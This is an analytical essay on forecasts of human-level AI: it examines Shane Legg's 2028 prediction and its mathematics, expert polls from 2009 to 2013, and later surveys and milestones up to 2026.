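Shane Legg forecast human-level AI by 2028, a year before Kurzweil's date. He told TIME in 2023 that he had settled on 2028 more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate on machine intelligence in 2003, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. Most AI researchers dismissed the forecast. Legg said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had thought him "pretty crazy" until both sharply shortened their own forecasts in 2023.

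People usually quote Legg's forecast as a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He published two versions of it in 2011, and 2028 means something different in each. In an interview with Alexander Kruel, he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. On 31 December he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his earlier prediction unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode (the most likely year) of 2025 and a mean (the probability-weighted average) of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years* attributes the 50-50 odds to the blog, but they come from the interview.

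### The mathematics of the two versions

A log-normal distribution suits a waiting time that can't be negative but might be very long. The wait is as likely to be shorter than the middle estimate by a given factor as longer by the same factor, so if the middle estimate is 20 years, a wait of less than 10 years is as likely as one of more than 40. The probability therefore rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly, and the long tail makes the mean later than the 50% date.

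Measured from the end of 2011, Legg's three dates in the interview are 7, 17 and 39 years away. The 50% wait is 2.4 times the 10% wait, and the 90% wait is 2.3 times the 50% wait. The two ratios are nearly equal, so a log-normal curve fits well. Its width depends on a number called sigma, which measures the spread of the logarithm of the wait. On any such curve the 10% and 90% points lie 1.28 sigmas on either side of the middle, so

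sigma = ln(39/7) / (2 × 1.28) ≈ 0.67

The blog version needs a different calculation. If m is the 50% wait, the mode of a log-normal curve is m × e^(−sigma²) and the mean is m × e^(sigma²/2). Legg's mode is 14 years away and his mean 17. Dividing one formula by the other gives

17/14 = e^(1.5 × sigma²)

which makes sigma about 0.36 and m about 15.9 years. The table shows what each version implies, with Legg's own figures in bold.

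| | Interview | Blog |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2022 | **2025** |
| 10% date | **2018** | 2021 |
| 50% date | **2028** | 2027 |
| Mean | 2032 | **2028** |
| 90% date | **2050** | 2036 |
| Chance by the end of 2026 | 43% | 43% |
| Chance of arrival after 2050 | 10% | under 1% |

The blog version of the forecast is much more confident than the interview version. Reaching 2050 without human-level AI would be extremely unlikely under the blog version, but only somewhat unlikely under the interview version. Both give a little under a one-half chance that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2026.

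Legg never named a starting year for the curve, so 2011 is an assumption. Starting in 2000 instead lowers the two sigmas to about 0.40 and 0.27 but leaves the chance of arrival by the end of 2026 between 43% and 45%. Treating his dates as the middle or start of a year, rather than the end, can raise that chance to about 50%.

Legg thus gave about a 57% chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2026, so its absence barely counts against his forecast. The two versions of the forecast can be told apart only if human-level AI still hasn't arrived by the late 2030s.

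### Why he chose those years

Legg gave the fullest account of his reasoning in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he assigned probabilities, 2025 remained the most likely year, but the chance he gave to the 2030s raised the average to 2028. His 90% range was 2018 to 2036. This differs slightly from the account in TIME, in which he had predicted 2028 all along. His older, plain prediction of 2025 was wrong. Legg also wrote that sceptics would deny AGI when it came, but they would deny it just as readily if it had not come, so the denials of 2026 don't support his forecast.

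Legg's argument began with hardware. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers on LINPACK, a standard test that times them on a large set of equations, and extended the line to 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. Japan's Fugaku reached less than half of the first figure in 2020, and the American machine Frontier passed it in 2022. The second looks out of reach on LINPACK, because El Capitan, the leader in November 2025, managed about 1.8 × 10^18. However, LINPACK uses 64-bit numbers, and speed at the 16-bit precision common in AI matters more for neural networks. At that precision, the 100,000 Nvidia chips that Musk's company xAI assembled in 2024 have a combined peak speed of about 10^20, which is earlier than Legg forecast.

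Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. But finding algorithms also depends on computing power. The calculations used to train GPT-4 would have taken more than 300 years at the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2009, so nobody could have discovered then that such a method worked. Legg partly allowed for this, writing that faster computers help researchers search for algorithms and let them use inefficient ones. He also noticed that graphics cards could speed up the training of neural networks about a hundredfold, three years before using them for this became standard practice.

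Legg looked to the brain for the algorithms, though in a different way from Kurzweil. Neuroscientists had found signs that the brain uses temporal difference learning, a method already familiar in AI, in which a learner repeatedly predicts future reward and corrects each prediction when the next one disagrees with it. Legg took this as a hint that reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, belonged in a workable AGI, and he thought each such hint greatly narrowed the range of designs worth trying. The hard part was the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles perception, language and planning. He doubted that neuroscientists would explain it in time to be useful, but guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would build "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models" to do its job.

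That guess has held up well, although most of the techniques he listed as candidates, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, fell out of use. A language model is a layered network that learns from a stream of data to generate what comes next, and OpenAI's GPT-2 was writing passable paragraphs in 2019. Developers later added reinforcement learning to teach such models to reason and carry out tasks. Engineers found their own substitute for the brain's software, as Legg expected, rather than copying it from scans, as Kurzweil expected.

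Legg made the connection in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. His doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had designed a theoretical agent called AIXI, which combines an ideal sequence predictor with a search for the actions that bring the most reward. Legg argued that anyone who builds a superb predictor has therefore solved much of the problem of building a general agent. The 2009 post is evidence that he held something like this view before the events, rather than fitting it to them in hindsight.

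The weak point of Legg's forecast was his certainty. In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, objected that equally clever and well-informed people had very different expectations. He argued that Legg needed an explanation of why they were wrong to be 90% sure that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Legg replied that hardly anyone followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together, and that the few he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with expertise in both AI and the brain, who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that he hoped Tenenbaum was right, but that cognitive science was unlikely to help anyone build AGI.

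Shulman made the stronger argument. A forecaster may reasonably trust his own reading of the evidence when choosing a central date, but a narrow range also requires him to rule out everyone else's reading. The wider version from the interview answers this objection much better, so it is odd that Legg returned to the old curve at the end of 2011. He did take the early end of his range seriously. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a London talk that Legg ended with a slide about a frightening scenario for that period.

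### The proto-AGI that was due by 2019

In the post of 31 December 2011, Legg added a prediction that is easier to check. He expected "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by which he meant a system with basic vision, sound processing, control of movement and language, all essentially learned instead of programmed in. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019 researchers had trained separate systems to perform some version of every ability on the list. Neural networks labelled photographs and transcribed speech, GPT-2 handled language, and an OpenAI robot hand had learned in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. A few projects combined several abilities, but the results were not very impressive outside a research paper. In 2017 Google researchers trained a single network called MultiModel to label images, transcribe speech and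 translate between languages, but it could not move anything. In the same year DeepMind trained an agent that could not hear but could follow written instructions to find its way around a simulated room and fetch objects, even when the instructions included some combinations of words it had not met in training.

People most often put forward DeepMind's Gato, released in May 2022, as Legg's proto-AGI. Its designers converted text, image patches, button presses and robot joint movements into one kind of numbered token, then trained a single network to predict the next token in recordings of 604 tasks. The network could caption pictures, hold a clumsy conversation, play Atari video games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On 450 of the tasks, it reached at least half the score of the expert it had learned to imitate. It correctly stacked blocks with shapes it had not seen in training about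 half the time.

Even Gato falls short of Legg's list, because it could not process sound. It was also limited in handling new problems, since it usually needed further training on demonstrations of a new task. On a strict reading, the forecast came true only around March 2025, more than five years late, when Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, which added robot movement to a family of models that already worked with text, images and sound.

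Legg could be called nearly right because the delay came from a lack of interest, not a missing discovery. Gato's network had 1.2 billion parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2 of 2019, and its basic design dated from 2017. A determined team could probably have built something similar on time. But Legg predicted that he would see such a system, and almost any failed forecast looks better if it gets credit for what people could have done. He also co-founded the laboratory best placed to try. The fairest verdict seems to be that he was right that the pieces would be there, but that the system arrived about two and a half years late, on a generous reading. Gato took about 30% longer than his limit of eight years. If human-level AI overran its 17 years by the same proportion, it would arrive in 2034, although one milestone is a poor guide to another.

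### Learning many games

Kruel also asked for a milestone that would indicate human-level AI was within five years. Legg suggested a machine that could learn "a really wide range of games" from a stream of raw perception and carry its understanding from one game to another. He said "we'll be getting close" at that point, but did not quite commit to five years.

DeepMind reached the first half early. By 2015 its DQN program had learned 49 Atari games from screen pixels, and in 2020 its successor, Agent57, beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used set. But both programs had to be trained from scratch on each game. Gato played many games with one network, but when its designers taught it a new one, *Boxing*, the earlier training did not help.

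Transfer between games came later. In March 2024 DeepMind described SIMA, an agent that plays commercial 3D video games by looking at the screen and using the keyboard and mouse. On average, a version trained on all the games but one did nearly as well on the missing game as a version trained only on that game. SIMA still played far worse than humans. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 are stronger evidence of learning unfamiliar games, although the model receives those games as simple grids of coloured cells, which is far from raw perception.

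The milestone therefore looks partly met in 2024 and mostly met by 2026. If human-level AI follows exactly five years after the milestone, it would arrive between 2029 and 2031, a little after Legg's date. The order of events supports his forecast more than the timing does. Machines learned single games, then many games, then began to transfer what they had learned. The systems that transferred learning best also came closest to human ability on other tasks.

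### From "human level" to "minimal AGI"

In December 2025 Legg again gave a 50% chance by 2028, this time for what he called minimal AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* gives his definition as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover everything human minds can do, including exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He expected it three to six years after minimal AGI, or between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028.

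Legg has kept his 50% date at 2028 for 14 years. By the calculation used for the invented Anna in the first section, the wait alone would have moved that date, by the end of 2025, to 2030 for the blog version of his forecast and 2035 for the interview version. To keep 2028, he must either think progress has been faster than he expected or have lowered his standard for human-level AI.

It is hard to say where the bar was in 2011. Legg told Kruel that "human level" was a rather vague term, since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. The precise definition he had at the time came from his doctoral work and measured intelligence in general:

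Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments get more weight. Nobody can compute K exactly, and its value depends on the type of computer the program is written for. The formula also doesn't specify what score a human would get. Legg told Patel that he had since moved to a more concrete standard, human intelligence in the kind of environment where people live.

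Legg's definition of AGI has been stable since then. In 2023 he described it as a machine that can do the cognitive things "people can typically do, possibly more", which is almost exactly what he called minimal AGI in 2025. His test for it has become stricter. In 2023 he wanted the machine to pass a broad set of tests, after which people would try and fail to find something that people can typically do and the machine can't. By 2025 he wanted the people looking for gaps to have months and full access to the details of the system.

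The evidence doesn't show that Legg kept his date by quietly lowering his standard, but what he wrote before 2012 is too vague to rule that out. If his original forecast covered the best human work as well as ordinary work, the date has slipped by three to six years, because 2028 is now his date for only "minimal" AGI. But the ordinary meaning of human-level AI is closer to minimal AGI than to full AGI, so it is fair to hold him to 2028.

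No system would pass his test at the end of 2026. The summary that Google DeepMind (2025) published with the podcast lists reasoning, continual learning and visual understanding as weak points of current AI. Reasoning has since improved a great deal, but finding ordinary office tasks that the best agents fail still takes an afternoon rather than months. Progress has also come in a different order than his two stages suggest. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks like one of the exceptional feats that he assigned to full AGI, and it came while AI was still failing at work that many people do every day. If this continues, the last obstacles to minimal AGI may be mundane, such as remembering what a colleague explained a week earlier.

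Legg has shown no sign of giving up the forecast. In an undated article, Aigazine reports that he described AGI as "on the horizon", repeated the 50% chance by 2028, and was hiring a senior economist to study the economy after AGI. The job opening is only weak evidence that he believes the forecast, because one salary costs Google little if he is wrong.

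## Expert polls taken between 2009 and 2013

Shane Legg admitted that the few people he had asked about his forecast were probably a biased sample. Four polls taken between 2009 and 2013 asked a wider group. The respondents were more cautious than Legg. The median year by which they saw a 50% chance of advanced machine intelligence ranged from 2035 to 2050 across the polls. However, each poll defined the event differently, and the largest had only 170 answers.

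### The four polls

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who helps run the conferences on artificial general intelligence, carried out the earliest poll with Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel at AGI-09, in Washington in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that 21 people took part. Eleven were at universities, six of them as doctoral students, and most of the others worked for research organisations or technology companies. All but four were doing AI research.

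Participants gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and going beyond human intelligence. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for third grade, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. The median date for a 10% chance was 2020 for all three. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that "Turing test" has several meanings. When participants asked which one to use, the organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute test.

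Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute handed out a questionnaire at their own conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. Thirty-five people, about 41% of those present, filled it in. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance of reaching that level, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Two people thought it would never happen.

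Respondents also estimated the chance that IBM's Watson would beat the best human champions at *Jeopardy!* in a match held within a month. The median estimate was 64.5%. Watson won, so that estimate's Brier penalty was about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of 50%. The median estimate favored the right outcome but was too cautious, although most respondents described themselves as well informed about machine intelligence.

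Alexander Kruel, the blogger who interviewed Legg, emailed a similar question to AI researchers in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) counts 37 usable answers, about half of them from people working on general intelligence, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Kruel asked about AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. This standard is easier than Oxford's because it leaves out social skills and most office work and allows uneven ability. It is also the only one of the four standards that someone could plausibly claim AI has now met. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports that claim for mathematics, but agents that fail more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks do not perform as well as its engineers.

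Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran the best-known poll between November 2012 and May 2013. As Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" so as not to put people off. They later regretted not saying whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

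Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups. The first was people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of large claims for the field. The second was attendees of two conferences on general intelligence held in Oxford in December 2012. The third was members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 (31%) responded. A few belonged to more than one group, and they counted those people's answers once in each group.

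Respondents also estimated how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once high-level machine intelligence existed. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 75% chance that it would happen within 30. The 30-year figure was 90% among conference-goers interested in general intelligence and 50% among the most-cited authors.

### The chance of arrival by the end of 2026

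None of these people gave a probability for 2026, but their dates imply one. At AGI-09, the median chance of a machine passing the Turing test was 10% by 2020 and 50% by 2040. If "by 2020" means before 2020 begins, seven of the 20 years between those dates will have passed by the end of 2026. Spreading the extra 40 percentage points evenly over the 20 years adds two points a year, or 14 points in seven years, which brings the total to 24%. The table gives the same calculation for the other polls.

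| Poll | Answers | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Chance by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, Turing test | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 | 24% |
| Oxford conference | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 | under 10% |
| Kruel's interviews | 37 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 | 18% |
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 21% |
| – general-intelligence conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 21% |
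| – philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 16% |
| – Greek association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| – most-cited authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 15% |

Taking each date as the end of the year instead lowers most of the figures by one to four percentage points. All of them are far below the 43% that Legg's forecast implies.

If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, that will be very weak evidence of which group judged best. The AGI-09 figure leaves a 76% chance of no arrival by then and the Oxford figure about 91%, a ratio of 1.2 to 1 in Oxford's favour. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should then favour Oxford by about 54 to 46. If it still has not arrived by the end of 2039, the ratio will only be about 1.4 to 1. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AGI-09 group, because a machine could pass an hour-long Turing test well before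 it could replace people in virtually all mental work.

A poll's median dates may also not match any one person's forecast. Suppose Carla gives 10%, 50% and 90% dates of 2020, 2045 and 2060, Dev gives 2025, 2030 and 2200, and Ed gives 2040, 2050 and 2090. The medians are 2025, 2045 and 2090, each from a different person. The real answers varied much more. At Oxford, the 50% dates ran from 2030 to 3050, so none has passed yet, and the middle half fell between 2040 and 2080.

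Müller and Bostrom's published medians also exclude people who ticked "never". For the 90% date, 28 of the 170 respondents did so, and counting their answers as later than any year would make the median later than the published 2075. Counting them this way makes little difference to the 50% date, for which only seven people ticked "never".

Of the 20 polls on AI Impacts' list of expert surveys, only one has a median date that has clearly passed. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or near AI. Their median estimate was that a computer would have adult human intelligence in 50 years, by 2022. That was wrong, but fewer than a third of them had expected it by 1992, so as a group they were much more cautious than the famous AI optimists of their day.

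### Whose opinions these were

People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it, attend conferences about it and answer questions about it. AI Impacts raises this selection problem for the AGI-09 and Kruel polls, and adds that people tend to be optimistic about how long their own projects will take. But people working on general intelligence had thought about the subject more than most AI researchers, so excluding them from polls would discard some of the most relevant knowledge.

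Sandberg and Bostrom warned at the time that their poll was an informal survey of a self-selected group, to be taken "with a large grain of salt". A reader of the online announcement, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), suggested that asking AI experts about human-level machines was like asking the Montgolfier brothers, who built the first hot-air balloons to carry people, when someone would land on the Moon. The brothers would have known what had been done but not what was still needed.

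Müller and Bostrom had a better defence, because they deliberately chose groups with different outlooks. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors had no particular attachment to general intelligence, and most of them would not have known who Müller and Bostrom were. Their median 50% date was still 2050, only ten years later than the enthusiasts' date. The enthusiasts supplied 72 of the 170 answers and so had a large influence on the headline figure of 2040. The other three groups all had medians between 2048 and 2050, which is probably a fairer summary of the poll.

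But this defence works only if the people who replied were typical of their groups, and only 10% of the Greek association and 29% of the most-cited authors replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. To check whether others had similar reasons for not replying, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by email to answer, and three did. The two most-cited authors among them expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, and the one philosophy-conference participant expected it much later. Müller and Bostrom reported no sign that non-respondents were more sceptical, but three answers could hardly have shown it. Only about 15 of the 100 most-cited authors are known to have given high-level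 machine intelligence at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2050.

An older poll suggests that the sample can matter a great deal. In 2006, the organisers of a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name asked when, at the earliest, machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". The wording accounts for part of the gap, since "every aspect" is a harder standard than "most professions". The economist Robin Hanson got a still more pessimistic result when he asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own specialities had moved towards human level in the past 20 years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10% of the way, and even at 10% every 20 years, getting all the way to human level would take 200 years.

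### Milestones, money and methods

It is too early in 2026 to judge predicted dates in the 2040s, but respondents also guessed how human-level AI would come about, and several of those guesses can be checked.

By the AGI-09 group's median dates, AI would solve third-grade problems first, then pass the Turing test, then produce Nobel-quality science. By 2023 GPT-4 was passing university-level exams, seven years before the group's median date for third-grade ones. One participant had warned that a program might pass third-grade exams through better language processing, without being as intelligent as a third-grader, which is a fair description of the language models of the early 2020s.

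The order of the other two is less clear. AI can pass for human in a five-minute chat, but the organisers had an hour in mind. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to two developers of AlphaFold, but that DeepMind program only predicts the shapes of proteins, so it is not the artificial scientist that the AGI-09 group was asked to imagine. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis comes closer.

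Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel reported in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011) that participants strongly disagreed about the order in which AI would reach different milestones. A few thought Nobel-quality science could come before passing the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its superior abilities and fake human failings to pass for a person. This difficulty proved real when Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5, which fooled only about half as many questioners without a human persona to play as it did with one.

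The group's predictions about the effect of funding have fared worse. Goertzel and his colleagues asked how much sooner the milestones would arrive if AGI research received $100 billion a year, and participants changed their estimates by only a few years. Several thought so much money would slow progress by drawing researchers into administration. Others said that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. The result is slightly less clear because a misprint gave some participants a figure of $1 billion instead.

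Large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, much of it for AI, and that spending produced most of the progress since 2020. Nobody knows what would have happened without it, but language models improve fairly predictably when developers train them with more computing power, which costs money. The sceptics were partly right, since eight researchers at Google developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017 at very little cost by later standards. A crash programme in 2009 might also have spent its $100 billion on methods that failed.

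At AGI-09, a strong majority of the experts polled preferred designs that combined several techniques, and the most popular single technique was probability theory. Müller and Bostrom asked people which of 17 approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and let them choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came top with 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience, with 42% each. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%.

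Those last three turned out to be the combination that worked. The average respondent ticked nearly five boxes, so someone ticking that many at random would have chosen neural networks 28% of the time. The experts chose them only a little more often than that, even though a large neural network running on graphics cards had won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin in autumn 2012, shortly before the first questionnaires went out. In the experts' defence, companies now combine language models with search, memory and other software, which looks a little like the integrated designs that many of them preferred. The core of each system is still one large network trained on a vast amount of data.

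Whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular brain, has so far contributed nothing to machine intelligence. In the general-intelligence group, 46% thought it would be among the most useful approaches. None of the most-cited authors did, and on this point their judgment was better.

### The 50% date since 2013

Larger surveys have since dealt with part of the sampling problem. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people (21%) answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) kept the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it much more strictly, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

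Grace and colleagues compared their respondents with 399 researchers who had not replied and found only small differences in seniority, gender and country. The two groups' opinions could still have differed, but this is a far better check than three emails. They also found that opinions varied with background in ways that expertise doesn't easily explain. The 50% date was 30 years away for respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years away for those who took it at a North American university. Seniority and citation count made no clear difference.

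A 2019 survey found little change in AI researchers' forecasts overall. However, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, respondents who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. Three years without human-level AI would have justified some delay, but not 14 years. These respondents were losing confidence while OpenAI was building the first of its large GPT models.

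AI Impacts repeated the 2016 questions almost unchanged in the summer of 2022, and the 50% date barely moved, to about 2060 (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By October 2023 the date had dropped to 2047, based on 1,714 answers (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). AI Impacts had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, so the two groups weren't identical, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious explanation for most of the change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the full results from 2,778 researchers.

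The latest survey was taken in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives the survey's 50% date as 2042. About 10% of the nearly 20,000 researchers invited answered, and the analysis covers 1,580 of those who did. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The survey was also taken before nearly all the progress that makes human-level AI look close in 2026.

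Mainstream researchers now give about the same date as Müller and Bostrom's respondents did more than a decade earlier, and for a definition that is harder to meet. This makes it less likely that the small polls reflected only the hopes of enthusiasts. It doesn't show that 2042 is right, because researchers moved their dates only after the breakthroughs and may have to move them again.

Wording affects the answers even more than the choice of expert. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The two questions are nearly the same, since an occupation is made of tasks, but respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every occupation within 122 years and every task within 45. In the December 2024 survey the 50% date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the date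 for tasks. The researchers could not fully explain the gap. Any one of these dates is therefore weak evidence, and the change between surveys that repeat the same question is better evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median year given was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Without that assumption, the date by which each group gave AGI an overall 50% chance is later. The institute's definition of AGI is strict, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

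Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, predict much earlier dates for more specific events. In July 2026 they expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI in October 2032. The weaker version must pass a Turing test, do well on two written exams and play an old Atari game. The stronger one must pass a harder Turing test that includes images and sound, answer expert-level questions, write programs and assemble a model car from its instructions. An AI could meet all these requirements without being able to do most people's jobs.

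In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet just over half also thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. A small online poll is weak evidence of what the whole field believes, but it is unlikely that a large minority of AI researchers would have said in 2010 that AGI was at most two years away.

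### Milestones that came early, and some that came late

The surveys since 2016 also asked about narrower achievements, and some of those forecasts have already proved badly wrong. In 2016 researchers gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates, by about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The comparison isn't perfect because the model wasn't tested under supervised exam conditions, but the forecast was still about 25 years too late.

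Researchers expected AI to begin routinely choosing and proving publishable theorems in about 2059. This has only partly happened. AI now proves theorems important enough for any leading journal, but people still choose most of the problems.

Another forecast in the December 2024 survey was even further off. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Todd warns that nobody has formally validated the result and that doing so could take several years.

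The milestone no longer depends on that claim, since the Riemann hypothesis is also on the list and its proof has passed formal checks. The remaining doubt is about how much credit AI deserves. Anyone who insists that AI must solve the problem alone can still wait for the verdict on Navier–Stokes, which will probably come before 2054.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that one quarter of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. If the Riemann proof counts, the Brier penalties are about 0.04 and 0.49. That gap is large, but it comes from one question, and the first group may have been optimistic on every question.

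Todd compared other forecasts from the same panel with what happened. Most people expected METR's time horizon, at the stricter standard of 80% success, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they had passed $100 billion by July. In 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 40% by the end of 2025.

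Some expert forecasts were too early, so it would be a mistake to bring all their dates forward. In 2016 researchers gave a 50% chance that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff by about 2022, and that one would assemble any Lego set from its instructions by about 2024. Both dates passed without such a robot. The respondents seem to have assumed that tasks people find hard, such as research mathematics, would also be hard for machines, and that machines would master everyday manual work much sooner.

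Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Müller and Bostrom had asked about machines able to do most human professions, so their respondents' choice of 2040 did not refer to an AI that proves famous theorems but leaves most people's jobs largely unchanged.

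## Forecasts of human-level AI by about 2020

In the polls, the median dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050. A few people had predicted it for around 2020 or earlier, and those dates have passed without it. Each of these forecasts depended on a particular way of building such a machine. Some forecasters wanted to copy the brain into a computer and others wanted to design a mind from its parts, but most of the progress since 2012 came from a third method.

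### Henry Markram's ten years

The neuroscientist Henry Markram ran the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which simulated small pieces of rodent brain on an IBM supercomputer. In July 2009, he told a conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a brain and that "we can do it within 10 years" (Markram 2009, *A brain in a supercomputer*). He said that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to talk to the audience. But three years earlier, he had said that the work "may not be completed in our lifetime", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*.

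In his talk, Markram said that only a handful of equations were needed, along with a very big computer. He described a model of 10,000 neurons that needed a laptop's worth of computing for each neuron. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than eight million times as many. To reach that size in ten years, the model would have had to double 23 times, or about once every five months.

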